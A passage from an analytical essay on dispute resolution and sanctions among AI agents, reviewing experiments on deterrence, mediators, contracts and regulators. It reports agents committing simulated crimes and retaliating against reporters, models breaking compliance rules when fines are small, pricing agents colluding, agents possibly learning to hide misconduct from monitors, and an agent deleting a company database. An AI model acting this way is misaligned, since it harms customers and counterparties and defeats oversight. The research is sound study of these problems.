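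Such software may also turn judging into prediction. A judge who follows the usual result every time will never discover that it is wrong. Agents would make this worse because they can act on a ruling quickly. If the first judge had wrongly decided that descriptions don't count, hundreds of sellers could stop translating them within hours.

Publishing decisions has another drawback. *When Transparency Backfires* (2026) reports that corruption in a group of agents grew worse when they could see everything the monitors did, including punishments. The agents could also see misconduct and failures of oversight. The paper calls for tests of selective disclosure. A marketplace might reasonably publish the rule in the translation case and the reasons for it, but not how it detects incomplete deliveries.

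### Appeal

The seller's owner thinks $25 is too much and wants to appeal. Ordinary courts will be little help, because in Quebec a court can set an award aside only on a short list of grounds, such as a serious breach of the agreed procedure, and cannot reconsider whether the arbitrator was right. Traders who want an appeal on the merits must therefore provide for one in their terms before a dispute arises.

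Kleros sends appeals to a larger jury. Enlarging a jury of AIs achieves very little, since by Kohli's measure going from five jurors to nine adds only about a fifth of an independent vote. An appeal is more useful if it goes to a judge likely to make different mistakes, which will usually mean a person. That person should read the evidence before seeing the AI's reasons, to reduce the temptation to defer to the AI.

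Appeals to a human can be affordable if they are rare. Suppose a marketplace's AI decides 10,000 disputes a month, the losers appeal 2% of them, and each appeal costs $30 of a person's time. The total is $6,000, or 60 cents per dispute. Charging appellants who lose would reduce the cost, though it might discourage people with a good case over a small sum. Some wronged parties will never appeal, so these 200 cases are a poor measure of how often the AI is wrong.

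### Who reviews the judges

A marketplace that earns a commission from sellers has a reason to judge them leniently, and one that runs agents should not hear cases against its own agents. Ruan (2026), in *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*, sees a related problem in most systems of agents, where the same agent plans its work, carries it out and decides whether it was good enough.

The proposed remedy separates powers among three branches. A legislative branch sets the terms of each task, an executive branch does the work in a protected computing environment, and an adjudicative branch checks the result before anyone releases it. Serious problems go to a "Judicial DAO" (decentralised autonomous organisation), a body whose members make decisions through software on a blockchain. In the translation case, one program would define what counts as a full catalogue, the seller's agent would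 translate it, and a third program would compare the two before the $40 was transferred.

This arrangement would have prevented the dispute if the definition had mentioned descriptions. Ruan illustrates it with a hypothetical example of international payments rather than testing it, so whether it would work across an economy is unknown. Ruan works for the foundation behind the project, whose design includes its own digital token. Ruan also acknowledges that more work is needed on why participants should accept the DAO's rulings as legitimate. Many DAOs give more votes to members with more tokens, so a large seller could buy influence over its judges.

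Separate branches also provide less protection if they all run on one model. The program that defines the catalogue, the one that translates it and the one that checks it might all overlook the descriptions. Anderson recommends that the models monitoring agents differ from those they monitor, and preferably come from another family. Even then, adding another AI reviewer may teach agents to hide their misconduct better if it still earns rewards.

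Chesterman argues that politically accountable people must have the last word. AI systems can help police other AI systems, but this has the same limits as industry self-regulation. And if some decisions are too important to hand to machines, machines cannot be the ones to enforce that limit. The argument is strongest when a person has something important to lose. Few people would want a public official to review every dispute over a $40 translation, but an official could review the judge that decides those disputes.

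One way to check an AI judge is to draw 100 of its verdicts at random each month and have people decide those cases afresh. If the judge is wrong 20% of the time, a sample of that size will usually show an error rate between 12% and 28%. The reviewers would need the power to suspend the judge and reopen its cases. If they found that it had misread "full catalogue", they could search the records for every dispute over the same words and correct the verdicts together.

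## Punishment, deterrence and prevention

Suppose the marketplace decides that the translation seller left out the descriptions on purpose. A refund would repay the shop owner, but the seller would lose only money it should never have kept. A seller that expects some victims not to complain can treat refunds as a business expense and keep cheating. To stop this, the marketplace needs a sanction on top of the refund.

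### What a sanction acts on

| Sanction | What it acts on | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Taking a deposit or other funds | The agent's resources, or those of the owner who supplied them | The agent has no money, or the owner replaces it |
| Narrower permissions | The agent's options | The agent does harm in ways it is still allowed to act |
| Refusal by others to deal with it | The agent's options and its owner's income | Some traders deal with it anyway |
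| Loss of registration | The agent's options, wherever traders check the register | The agent returns under a new name |
| Retraining | The agent's later behaviour | The agent learns to hide the offence |
| Deletion | One running program, and whatever its owner invested in it | Other copies keep running |

Narrowing an agent's permissions limits what it can do even if it doesn't respond to penalties, while a fine changes its behaviour only if it notices the loss and adjusts. Some pricing programs adjust automatically because they learn from a numerical reward as they trade. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* suggests subtracting a penalty from that reward, so that the fine retrains the program. Agents built on language models don't usually learn this way while in use. For them, the paper suggests rejecting the offending output and making the agent try again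 under stricter limits, or lowering a score that helps decide who gets valuable deals.

Blycha and colleagues conclude that punishing an AI agent after it breaks a rule has no demonstrated effect on what it does next. They contrast agents with people, who remember paying a fine, and with companies, which act through people who can lose their jobs. When an agent breaks a rule, its owner may pay months later, and nothing conveys that experience to the agent before it acts again.

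### When cheating stops paying

On the account of crime that the economist Gary Becker gave in 1968, a penalty deters when

chance of a report × chance of proof × penalty > gain

In the boycott example, the seller saves $22 by delivering a worthless translation instead of a good one. If half of the victims complain and the marketplace can prove four-fifths of the complaints, the seller has a 40% chance of having to pay. A $40 refund then costs the seller $16 on average, so cheating is still profitable. To deter it, the marketplace would have to take more than $55 from each proven cheat, which is the refund plus a penalty of over $15.

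In this formula, doubling the chance of a penalty has the same effect as doubling the penalty. But research on human offenders finds that the certainty of getting caught deters them more than the severity of the punishment.

### Preventing crimes and punishing them

*Guardrails Between Agents* (November 2026) tested whether either kind of deterrence works on AI agents. Hyland-Wood and colleagues rebuilt the simulated town of Emergence World and ran it 79 times, each time with ten agents for two or three simulated days. They ran every agent on a Grok model because the original Grok town had been so violent. The agents had 39 tools, four of which were for committing crimes: punching, intimidation, theft and arson.

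The researchers compared deterrence with prevention, in which software checks each action before it takes effect and blocks crimes. Under deterrence, the crime went ahead, a victim or witness could report it, and the offender was penalized if the report was proven. In some runs, proof depended on witnesses, and reports succeeded about as often as police in New South Wales take legal action over the same kind of crime. In other runs, proof came from a shared record of signed actions.

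The first study had 21 runs. Software set to refuse all crimes blocked all 87 attempts, 73 of them by a single agent, Anchor. Signing and logging every action made no clear difference when nothing used the log. Other runs allowed a fixed number of each crime. The limits held, but in one run the agents used up their allowance of intimidation and turned to punching, which suggests that prevention has to cover every harmful action and not just the most common one. Preventing crime also doesn't guarantee a healthy town, since one of the three towns without crime collapsed because its agents ran out of energy.

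In the second study, of 26 runs, prevention again stopped every crime. The towns with deterrence had more crime than the towns with no enforcement. Over five runs of each setup, there were 267 crimes when proof came from witnesses, 260 when it came from the shared record, and 191 with no enforcement. This was a poor test of deterrence, because agents could report a crime only by going to the police station, and they reported only 54 of the 527 crimes in the towns with deterrence.

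The third study therefore let agents report crimes from anywhere, and they reported about a third of them. With witnesses, 42% of reports were proven. With the shared record, 92% were proven, and the rest matched no crime. There were also fewer offences with the shared record (118, compared with 154 with witnesses), and this difference appeared in four of the five pairs of runs.

It is harder to say why crime fell. Hyland-Wood and colleagues attribute the drop to the agents other than Anchor, whose crimes fell from 28 to 11. But their totals imply that Anchor's crimes also fell, from 126 to 107, slightly more than half of the total drop. With so few runs, either change could be due to chance. The researchers had also truthfully told the agents that proof was certain, so the agents may have responded to the announcement and not to the proof itself.

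Anchor received 54 of the 57 sanctions in the third study and kept committing crimes. The median time between a sanction and the same agent's next crime was one simulated hour. Sanctioned agents also committed crimes against those who had reported them, 32 in this study and 61 in the one before. Such attacks could undermine deterrence by making victims afraid to report, although reporting did not visibly collapse here.

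### Why crime still paid

An agent that intimidated another gained 80 points of Influence, a score that raised its pay for work. It lost 210 points if the crime was reported and proven. Agents reported about 33% of crimes, so the expected loss from an intimidation was about 69 points when proof was certain (0.33 × 210). When proof depended on witnesses, who proved 48.6% of reported intimidations, the expected loss was about 34 points. Both losses are smaller than the 80-point gain, so offenders gained Influence on average.

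The report rate would have had to exceed 38% (80 ÷ 210) with certain proof, or 78% with witnesses, to make crime no longer worthwhile. The town could instead have kept the same report rate and raised the penalty to about 243 points with certain proof, or about 500 with witnesses.

A few more reports probably wouldn't have stopped Anchor, even though a report rate of 33% is close to 38%. In the second study, the researchers removed the practical benefits of Influence. Crime fell in three pairs of runs and rose in the other three, so the agents do not seem to have been offending for the points. Anchor's profile included an instruction to "manufacture productive conflict", including through physical confrontations, and in its reasoning Anchor treated being reported as more conflict. It would have been better to make whoever wrote the profile change it.

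### When the host cheats

In the earlier studies, one honest system checked every action and judged every report. In the fourth study, which had 20 runs, the researchers divided the agents among three organisations and let Anchor's organisation run the platform. When that organisation was honest, its software blocked every attempted crime.

The researchers then programmed the host to allow its own agents' crimes, delete them from the log and regularly file false reports against the other organisations' agents. Anchor committed 71 crimes, more than half of them against agents of its own organisation. The host upheld none of the agents' 42 complaints but all 55 of its own false reports, and so penalised innocent agents.

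The same tricks failed against the shared record. An action took effect only if both other organisations' software accepted it, and a report counted only if organisations other than the accused's confirmed it. Five runs with the cheating organisation produced no crimes and no false convictions.

The agents did little to resist the dishonest host. The honest organisations' agents did not stop complaining, as the researchers had expected. They filed 3 complaints on the first day and 24 on the second, though none had succeeded. No agent proposed expelling a member of the cheating organisation, although the rules allowed it.

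The cheating organisation never refused its rivals' lawful actions. If every other organisation must accept an action before it takes effect, one hostile member might be able to veto honest trade. A marketplace using this system would need a way to overrule unjustified refusals, and would have to decide whom to trust with that power.

All four studies used one model, and one agent with instructions to seek conflict committed most of the crimes. Each condition had only three to five runs, too few to test for statistical significance, and the runs were too short for a bad reputation to matter much. The researchers also had an interest in the result, because two of them designed the protocol behind the shared record and all three designed the rules that blocked crimes. They did register their hypotheses in advance and publish every run, which reduces the risk of bias. The agents had no way to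 attack the protocol, so the studies do not show how secure it is.

Prevention also works only against harms that software can recognise. In the simulated town, agents could still mislead or insult one another in permitted messages. Hyland-Wood and colleagues accept that deterrence still has a role where nobody can block a harmful act in advance.

### Models that respond to threats

Other experiments suggest that Anchor was an unusually hard case. In *Law in Silico*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) had language models play 10,000 people with different ages, incomes and backgrounds. Each had the chance to commit a crime, such as shoplifting from a luxury store or attacking someone with a bottle in a bar. Crime rose sharply when the models were told that people rarely got into trouble for it, and nobody offended when they were told that serious consequences were likely.

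This shows that a model understands deterrence, but not that a threat would deter the model itself. The model may only have predicted what such a person would do. Each character also made only one choice and never experienced a punishment.

A second simulation by Wang and colleagues more closely resembles a continuing legal system. An agent playing a company tried to maximise profit at the expense of three agents playing its workers. When new laws raised the penalty for one kind of exploitation, the company switched to another that the laws did not yet cover, much as the agents in Hyland-Wood's town moved from intimidation to punching. When the courts were corrupt, the workers filed about half as many lawsuits, and the company filed five times as many. The workers lost faith in a failed institution, unlike the agents that kept complaining to the dishonest host.

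The best evidence on current models comes from *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026), which asked 12 models to choose a supplier of toner cartridges for an office. A state regulation required the supplier to have an environmental certificate. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and an uncertified one charged $2,800, so breaking the rule saved the company $2,400.

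When the prompt stated the requirement but no penalties, Gemini 3 Flash complied every time. When the prompt added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, compliance fell to 34%. It returned to 100% with a likely audit and a fine of $7,200. GPT-OSS and Qwen 3.5 complied every time with or without the small fine. Gemini apparently treated the small fine as the price of breaking the rule. Similarly, economists found that more parents arrived late at daycare centers after the centers introduced a fine for lateness.

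News of a real penalty was more effective. Under a softer wording of the rule and with the small fine, Grok 4.1 Fast complied in only 8% of cases, but this rose to 92% when the prompt mentioned that a peer company had been fined. Gemini's compliance rose from 12% to 80%. News that a peer had escaped an audit lowered compliance in some models, by 28 percentage points for Grok and 41 for Nemotron. Publicising punishments may therefore backfire if everyone can also see who avoided them.

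The original violent town also ran on Grok 4.1 Fast, so Anchor's persistence probably came more from its instructions than from a general indifference to penalties among Grok models. The fine would have worked against the purchasing agents' goal of saving a company money, whereas a penalty did not take away the conflict that was Anchor's goal. However, under the softer wording and the small fine, mentioning an urgent deadline reduced the purchasing agents' compliance to 9% or less for every model.

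The purchasing agents responded to a description of a penalty, and nobody tested whether they behaved better after paying one. Some older experiments in which agents could penalise each other had discouraging results. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) repeated a well-known human experiment in which players decide how many tokens to contribute and can pay to punish one another. The chance to punish raised people's contributions in the final round by about 12 tokens but lowered the agents' by between 0.25 and 2.32, depending on model size. The agents didn't seem to retaliate, since the punishment they received in one round barely predicted how much they gave in the next.

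These results suggest that a marketplace should put news of an agent's penalty, or of another agent's, in the instructions or memory the agent reads before its next decision, rather than rely on the agent to learn from being penalized. The penalty also has to be large enough, because a small fine can be worse than no fine.

### Raising penalties and restoring trust

A marketplace may hesitate to impose a large penalty for a first offence that could be an accident. Ostrom's answer is to start with a small penalty and raise it with each further offence. Pitt and colleagues tested this on simple programs. *From Firms to Computation* (2025) adds this rule to the prisoner's dilemma by counting each player's defections and increasing its penalty as the count rises.

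In the version of the game used in the apology experiment, a player that exploits a cooperator takes no penalty points, while two players who cooperate take 2 each. Suppose each earlier defection adds one point to the penalty for the next. After three defections, a player would take 3 points for exploiting a cooperator, so it would do better to cooperate. *From Firms to Computation* predicts that agents that plan ahead will stop defecting sooner, because they can foresee the later penalties.

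Graduated sanctions deter an agent only if it lasts long enough to reach the heavier penalties. A translation seller that runs for one night can commit two or three lightly punished offences and disappear, and one that returns under a new name starts again with a clean record. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), a plan for agents that jointly maintain a store of knowledge, accepts that some agents will remember nothing. For these agents, graduated sanctions serve as containment. Limiting how often an agent can act slows the harm and alerts the operator that something needs fixing.

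Blycha and colleagues propose that an agent's peers apply graduated sanctions. The other traders would reduce an offender's standing in proportion to its offense and restore it after the offender made amends. For example, buyers might accept the translation seller only for orders under $20, paid on delivery, until it had refunded its victims and completed 20 orders properly.

The chance of being reinstated gives the seller a reason to pay its refunds. A seller that is barred for good has nothing more to lose under its old name, so it has a strong reason to return under a new one. Narrowing an agent's permissions is also safer than shutting it down if others depend on it. Blycha and colleagues suggest that the traders' contracts specify how much notice an offender gets and how long it has to remedy a breach.

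Peers have their own interests, though. A competing seller might exaggerate a minor fault, and a buyer who needs a catalogue by morning might ignore the limits. A remedy also may not show that a seller has improved, because a program can issue a refund without changing, whereas a person who makes amends may have learned something. The marketplace could ask the owner to show what had changed, then test the seller with a few prepaid orders before restoring it.

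### Outlaws

The most severe penalty peers can impose is to stop dealing with an agent altogether. Leibo and colleagues compare this to medieval outlawry, in which a court could remove a person's legal protection so that private people could punish them without committing an offence.

An agent's equivalent would be the loss of its registration. Law-abiding agents would refuse to trade with it, and any that did trade with it would risk sanctions themselves. The threat of sanctions addresses a problem in Hadfield and Weingast's model, where a buyer who gains little from a boycott may not join. Leibo and colleagues add that the system could reward others for seizing an outlaw's assets. This seems risky because every trader would then have a financial interest in getting its rivals outlawed. The cheating host also showed how easily false reports can succeed.

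Cancelling an agent's registration takes effect quickly only if other traders hear about it. In Blycha and colleagues' scheme, cancellation also withdraws the authority of every helper program that got its authority from the offending agent. A trader that hasn't heard may still accept the old credentials until they expire, so credentials that last an hour limit this risk to an hour. Under common law, the owner may remain bound by deals the agent made in that time with traders who had no reason to know about the cancellation.

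An outlawed agent that can still pay for computing power can carry on in an informal economy, trading with those who don't check the register. It may become more dangerous, since it no longer has a lawful income to protect. Its owner may also replace it with a new agent. Blycha and colleagues would bar the owner from registering again, while Leibo and colleagues suggest accepting the new agent on probation.

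They also describe a version in which some of the penalty spreads to an offender's associates. Agents that supervised it might face extra monitoring, and peers that failed to watch it might go on probation. This gives agents a reason to report one another, which many models otherwise fail to do. But it also punishes agents that did nothing wrong, and it could encourage a group to hide an offence that would count against all of them.

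### Does anyone deserve the punishment?

Deterrence and containment are meant to prevent future harm, but many victims also want the wrongdoer to suffer for what it did. If an agent drains a family's savings through a fault nobody could have foreseen, the family may still feel that someone should be punished, even after an insurer repays the money and the developer fixes the fault.

The philosopher John Danaher named this problem in "Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap" (2016). People who suffer a serious harm tend to look for someone who deserves punishment. As machines take over more activities, they will cause more of the harm. But a machine does not seem capable of deserving punishment, and its makers and owners will often have done nothing bad enough to deserve it either. Danaher warned that the public might then turn on a scapegoat or lose confidence in the law. He also saw an opportunity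 for people who think the law should rely less on retribution.

Leibo and colleagues cite the legal scholar Christina Mulligan's (2017) argument that punishing a machine can meet a victim's psychological need for justice. On this view, the purpose of the punishment is to help the victim, so it doesn't matter whether the machine deserves or even notices it.

The evidence that punishing AI agents would help is weak. Lima and colleagues surveyed more than 3,500 people for "The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems" (2021). Respondents wanted to punish automated agents that had caused harm, even though they did not think the agents had minds. But they doubted that punishment would achieve retribution or deterrence, and they were unwilling to let the agents own the assets needed to pay a fine. The survey asked about imagined cases, so real victims might feel differently.

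The philosopher Steven Kraaijeveld (2020) offers another reply by questioning the desire for retribution. If people evolved to want revenge because it once helped them survive, the strength of the feeling is poor evidence that anyone deserves to suffer. An unsatisfied urge to punish would then be unpleasant, but it would not show that justice had failed. This may be right, but Danaher's practical worry remains, because people could lose trust in a court that ignores the feeling even if the feeling is unjustified.

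The gap may also be narrower than it looks. In Hyland-Wood's town, Anchor threw the punches, but a person had written confrontation into the profile. In the fourth study, an operator's code let the crimes through and convicted the innocent. If something similar happened in a real marketplace, the victims would have a person to blame. Blame is harder to assign when everyone involved took reasonable care.

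Even then, a court can give victims part of what they want without punishing anything. It can find publicly that they were wronged and explain how it happened. If it also orders the agent's deletion, it can justify the order by the danger of leaving the agent running, without deciding what the agent deserves.

Punishing a machine may satisfy people too easily. A company whose agent had emptied hundreds of accounts could publicly delete it, keep a copy and hope that the anger passed. A court should therefore finish investigating the company before allowing the deletion, especially since the agent and its logs may be the best evidence against the company.

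## Courts, contracts and mediators compared

The courts, contracts and fines described so far come from separate experiments, so it is hard to tell which works best. Ng and Shen (2026), in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, tested eight arrangements in the same simulated market. Its 18 agents all ran on DeepSeek-V3 and were instructed to maximise their own points, with no obligation to cooperate. Each agent could make only one of three goods, at a cost of 1 point per unit, and earned 3 points for each unit it consumed of the other two.

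The agents bartered with a fixed set of seven to nine neighbours. An agent that received an offer could accept it, reject it, or take the goods and send nothing back. Each run lasted 200 rounds. The researchers added four cheats after round 50, four more after round 100 and eight more after round 150, all programmed to defect on every trade. Agents could always send messages, and seven of the arrangements added something else. The scores below are the average points per honest agent, added up over the rounds.

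| Arrangement | What it added | Rounds 1–50 | Rounds 151–200 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mediation | A neutral program carried out a trade if both sides asked it to | 359 | 407 | 1,556 |
| Changing partners | Agents could cut links to cheats and request new ones | 339 | 336 | 1,352 |
| Regulator | Software warned, fined and then suspended repeat offenders | 318 | 319 | 1,288 |
| Communication only | Nothing | 318 | 283 | 1,209 |
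| Contracts | Two agents could sign a deal with a penalty of 6 for breach | 271 | 287 | 1,130 |
| Reputation | Everyone saw a score based on each agent's past trades | 283 | 256 | 1,105 |
| Court | A victim could file a complaint for a fee of 1 | 206 | 189 | 852 |
| Costly sanctions | An agent could spend 1 point to cost another agent 3 | 189 | 160 | 685 |

Before trading began, the agents proposed rules for the mediator and voted on them. They then used the mediator for 57.8% of trades. Contracts took more work, because each pair had to draft, review and sign a new one for every deal. The other side rejected or ignored 30% of the 4,817 proposed contracts, and agents broke 21% of those that came due. The market with contracts had 2,717 trades, compared with 12,563 in the market with communication only.

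The reputation score changed slowly because each trade counted for a tenth of the new score and the old score counted for the rest. Newcomers started with a perfect 1, so an agent that cheated its first five partners would still have had a score of 0.59.

Ng and Shen ran each arrangement only once, with one model, so small differences in the table mean little. In a later test of mediation, they replaced the programmed cheats with language models given simple instructions to do harm, and the honest agents' total rose by 14%. Ng and Shen think the saboteurs accidentally gave the others more chances to trade. Chance variation between runs could also explain the rise, and the gap between the contracts and communication-only arrangements is about half that size.

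The mediator was also free to use and could not cheat, advantages that a real one would lack. Mediation beat communication alone by 347 points per agent, or 6,246 points across 18 agents. Agents used the mediator for about 4,815 trades, each with two sides, so a fee of roughly 0.65 points per side, about a third of what each side gains from swapping one unit for another, would have cancelled the lead.

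### When a complaint is worth filing

In the simulated court, an adjudicator checked each complaint against a public record of trades. A guilty defendant paid 5 points, of which the victim received 3. An agent whose complaint failed lost the filing fee of 1 and paid a further fine of 2. If *p* is the chance of winning, a complaint gains the victim on average

3*p* − 1 − 2(1 − *p*) = 5*p* − 3

The victim therefore gains on average by filing only if its chance of winning is above 60%. In general, that chance has to exceed (fee + fine) ÷ (compensation + fine), provided the court keeps the fee whatever the result.

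| Terms | Chance of winning needed |
|---|---|
| Fee raised to 2 | 80% |
| Original terms | 60% |
| Fee returned to winners | 50% |
| Victim receives the whole penalty of 5 | 43% |
| No fee | 40% |
| No fine for a failed complaint | 33% |

Dropping the fine helps victims who are unsure of winning most, and the fee alone would still make a false complaint unprofitable unless it had more than a one-in-three chance of succeeding. Even a victim certain to win got back only 2 points after the fee, while a unit it had paid for and never received was worth 3.

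Ng and Shen attribute the court's poor result to the fee and the risk of a fine, and report that victims rarely took defectors to court. This can be only part of the explanation. The public record showed who had defected, so an honest victim should have been nearly certain of winning. A rarely used court should also have had little effect on the market, yet in the first 50 rounds, before any cheats had joined, honest agents scored 206 with the court and 318 with communication only. The option to sue may have made agents trade less, or the run may simply have gone badly.

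The experiment also put every arrangement based on penalties at a disadvantage. The added cheats would have defected no matter how large the fine was, so a court could compensate their victims but could not deter the cheats. The purchasing agents in Okamoto's experiments, by contrast, often obeyed a rule once they expected a large enough fine.

### Contracts against mediators

Contracts did much better in a larger comparison. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had six language models, counting one Gemini model twice (with reasoning on and off), play four games in every combination. One game was the prisoner's dilemma, and the other three pose a similar conflict between private and shared gain. In this version of the dilemma, two cooperators score 2 each and two defectors score 1 each. If only one player defects, the defector scores 3 and the cooperator scores 0.

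A contract can remove the temptation by making a lone defector give its victim 2 points. The defector then ends up with 1 point instead of 3, so it does better to cooperate. A mediator can do the same without transferring any points. If both players hand it their decisions, it cooperates for both. If only one does, it defects for that player. A player who stays out to exploit the other then scores 1 instead of the 2 it would have scored by joining.

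The researchers scaled the results so that 0 meant everyone defected and 1 meant everyone cooperated. With no mechanism, the models averaged 0.07. Seeing a new partner's past moves raised the average to 0.32, and playing repeatedly with the same partner raised it to 0.59. With mediation it reached 0.70, and with contracts 0.80. The researchers then simulated users who kept switching to whichever models earned more. The scores for repetition, mediation and contracts all rose to at least 0.99, while the score with no mechanism fell to 0.02.

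These differences arose because the models used some mechanisms better than others. Tewolde and colleagues proved that all four can in theory sustain full cooperation among selfish players, although universal defection remains stable too. Giving agents more information, by also showing them how a partner's earlier partners had behaved, lowered the reputation score from 0.32 to 0.23.

Contracts probably did better here than in the marketplace because they took less effort. The players in each game voted for one contract, so one good draft was enough, and the software made the payments. But the gains were uneven. Gemini without reasoning averaged 1.14 under contracts, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, while Claude averaged 0.56. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) likewise found that agents bargained poorly when their positions were unequal.

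### Who pays for punishment

A free-rider enjoys a shared benefit without contributing to it. Punishment can discourage free-riding, but punishing is itself a service to others. Suppose an agent can spend 1 point on a sanction that stops a cheat from taking a unit worth 3 points from one of eight neighbours. The sanction saves the group 3 points, but the punisher had only a one-in-eight chance of being the next victim, so its own expected gain is less than 0.4 points, which is below the 1 point it spends. Each neighbour would rather that another did the punishing, and perhaps nobody does. Economists call this the second-order free-rider problem.

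An agent that cooperates with everyone, including cheats, can also be considered a free-rider because it leaves others to discourage cheating. Victims may fail to file complaints for a similar reason, since they pay the fee while the defendant's future customers get most of the protection. Compensation gives victims a personal reason to file.

Costly sanctions came last, which Ng and Shen attribute to this problem. But if agents had merely declined to punish, the market with sanctions should have done about as well as the one with communication only, and it scored little more than half as much. It seems more likely that agents bought sanctions and wasted points hurting one another.

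In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of a model play a game of 15 rounds, each starting every round with 20 tokens. Each round, the agents chose between a group without sanctions and one where members could spend a token to give another member a reward of 1 token or a penalty of 3. They could also contribute tokens to their group's pool, which grew by 60% before being divided equally among the members. If all seven joined the same group, an agent got back only 0.23 of each token it contributed.

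Older models without extended reasoning contributed between 13.7 and 18.7 tokens on average, and none of them free-rode (gave 5 tokens or fewer). People in the original experiment gave 18.3. Among the reasoning models, o1-mini gave 5.4 tokens and free-rode 69% of the time, and o1-preview gave 9.2 and free-rode 51% of the time. o1-mini joined the group with sanctions in only 28% of its choices, so it usually avoided both being penalized and spending tokens to penalize others. Models that joined mostly gave rewards, whereas people had punished more often than they rewarded. Two of the five reasoning set-ups were run only once each.

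Newer models do not fit this contrast. Tewolde and colleagues found that recent models defected in one-off games with or without reasoning, and only the older GPT-4o often cooperated. But they told every model to maximise its own score, while the 2025 experiment set no goal. *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* (Huang, Tharas and colleagues, 2026) also tested models in one-off games without setting a goal, and the result was much the same. Of five models, only GPT-4o behaved as though the other player's score clearly mattered.

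Recent reasoning models can still cooperate when their partner is generous. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (de Melo, Feng and colleagues, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 played 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against scripted partners. The models cooperated 91% of the time with generous partners and 18% of the time with exploitative ones. They differed most in the last round, when nobody could retaliate. In that round, Claude always cooperated with a generous partner, while GPT-5.2 always defected.

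Training also affects how much agents contribute. In a similar contribution game, *Avalon-M1* tracked a model during training on group rewards. Without punishment, average contributions fell from 81% of the agents' tokens at step 100 to 31% at step 150. With punishment available, they stayed between 94% and 97% throughout. The 2025 result is therefore best read as a finding about particular models. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) found that some capable models withheld help even when they had nothing to lose by helping, but that tiny incentives were enough to change this.

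### A regulator that needs no complaint

A group can also avoid the second-order problem by appointing someone whose only job is to punish. This matters most when the victims are outside the group. For example, customers may never learn that they are paying too much because two sellers have quietly stopped competing.

In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) simulated two firms that sold the same two products. Prices fell as total output rose, so both firms could profit if each concentrated on one product and left the other to its rival. The researchers compared a market without rules, one where the firms' instructions prohibited collusion, and one with an automated regulator that watched each firm's output for signs of a divided market. The regulator issued a warning, then fines of 35%, 75% and 100% of a round's profit, and could suspend a firm. Firms that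 resumed competing could regain good standing.

The researchers ran each version 90 times with three models, alone and in pairs, and graded collusion from 0 to 4. The average grade was 3.1 without rules, 3.0 with the written prohibition and 1.8 with the regulator. Severe collusion occurred in 50%, 44% and 5.6% of runs, respectively. When both firms ran on GPT-5 Mini, collusion was higher with the prohibition than without rules.

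The regulator looked for largely the same signs that the researchers used to grade the outcome, so some firms may have learned to avoid them while keeping prices high. Total profits did fall by 16%, but that drop includes the effect of 427 fines. Ng and Shen adapted this design for the regulator in their market, where it scored only slightly higher than communication alone. It did produce the most equal results, with a Gini index of 0.07 against 0.22 under mediation.

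### What a contract cannot mention

Suppose a translation seller can work carefully or carelessly, and the marketplace cannot tell which before the buyer publishes the catalogue. A contract can require a complete file in Spanish, but it cannot make payment depend on care. Huang and colleagues prove a general result about such gaps by grouping situations that contract terms cannot distinguish. If the best conduct differs between two situations in the same group, a single rule will be wrong in at least one of them. If selfish agents in some of those situations would always have reason to depart from the best outcome, no rule written in those terms can secure it, and even the best rule leaves an average loss greater than zero.

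The theorem assumes much of this conclusion, since one of its conditions is that selfish agents would depart from the best outcome under every available rule. Huang and colleagues accept that this condition fails if a contract can cover everything relevant, or if unlimited payments can depend on the right result. The theorem's importance therefore depends on how often real contracts fall short. The May 2026 version of *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* said that no "realistic" mechanism could remove the loss, while the conference abstract says no "common" one can.

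Their experiments added a hidden choice between high and low effort to the prisoner's dilemma. Agents told to maximise their own payoff cooperated about 82% of the time under an enforced contract, but they saved effort wherever the contract could not detect it and scored only about 40% on reaching the best joint outcome. Agents told to maximise the group's total scored over 99% even without a contract, as one would expect from the instruction. Models given neither instruction scored 9% without an agreement and 89% with a written one that nobody enforced, so for them a promise worked about as well as an enforced contract.

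Huang and colleagues describe an agent that cares about the group as one that maximises

own payoff + λ × the group's total payoff

In the prisoner's dilemma from *CoopEval*, cooperating with a cooperator is worth 2 + 4λ and defecting is worth 3 + 3λ, so an agent cooperates when λ is above 1. *CoopEval* estimates λ at about 4 for GPT-4o and between 0 and 0.11 for the four other models.

Raising λ would be unsafe in some markets. A single selfish agent can exploit a group that trusts everyone, so agents would need a way to verify one another's motives. A purchasing agent that cared as much about the seller's profit as about its own principal's money might pay too much. Two sellers that care about each other are also well placed to collude against their customers.

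### What a mediator cannot prevent

A mediator works best when two parties exchange things that software can count. It can hold the shop owner's $40 until a Spanish file arrives, but it would also release the money for a careless translation. Many wrongs involve no exchange. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database had not agreed to a trade with anyone, so a mediator would have had nothing to hold. Software that blocks forbidden actions can prevent some of these wrongs.

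A mediator would also make some harmful deals easier to keep. Two sellers that agree to fix prices each still have a reason to undercut the other, and a mediator that set both prices would prevent this. Tewolde and colleagues warn that their mechanisms could help agents collude in this way.

Lies are another problem. In the most damaging attack on Ng and Shen's mediated market, saboteurs sent honest traders plausible suspicions about one another that nobody could check. In rounds 51 to 100, trades between honest agents fell from 1,912 to 1,367, and over the whole run their score fell by 13%. The mediator could guarantee a trade only after both sides had decided to make it. A real mediator might also keep the goods or favour a regular customer, and its victims would need someone else to complain to.

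Courts therefore remain necessary, but if mediators handled simple exchanges, most of the remaining complaints would concern poor quality, false statements or harm to outsiders. These are harder to prove than a missing delivery, and many honest victims would be unsure of winning, so a court for such cases should fine complainants only for complaints it judges dishonest.

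## Whether a legal order among AIs would protect people

If AI agents develop working courts, contracts and mediators of their own, a shop owner might benefit from them for as long as the agents need customers. But a legal order mainly protects those whose support it depends on. In Hadfield and Weingast's model, two powerful buyers could safely ignore a peasant who bought from the same seller, and people might one day be in the peasant's position.

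### A country to retire to

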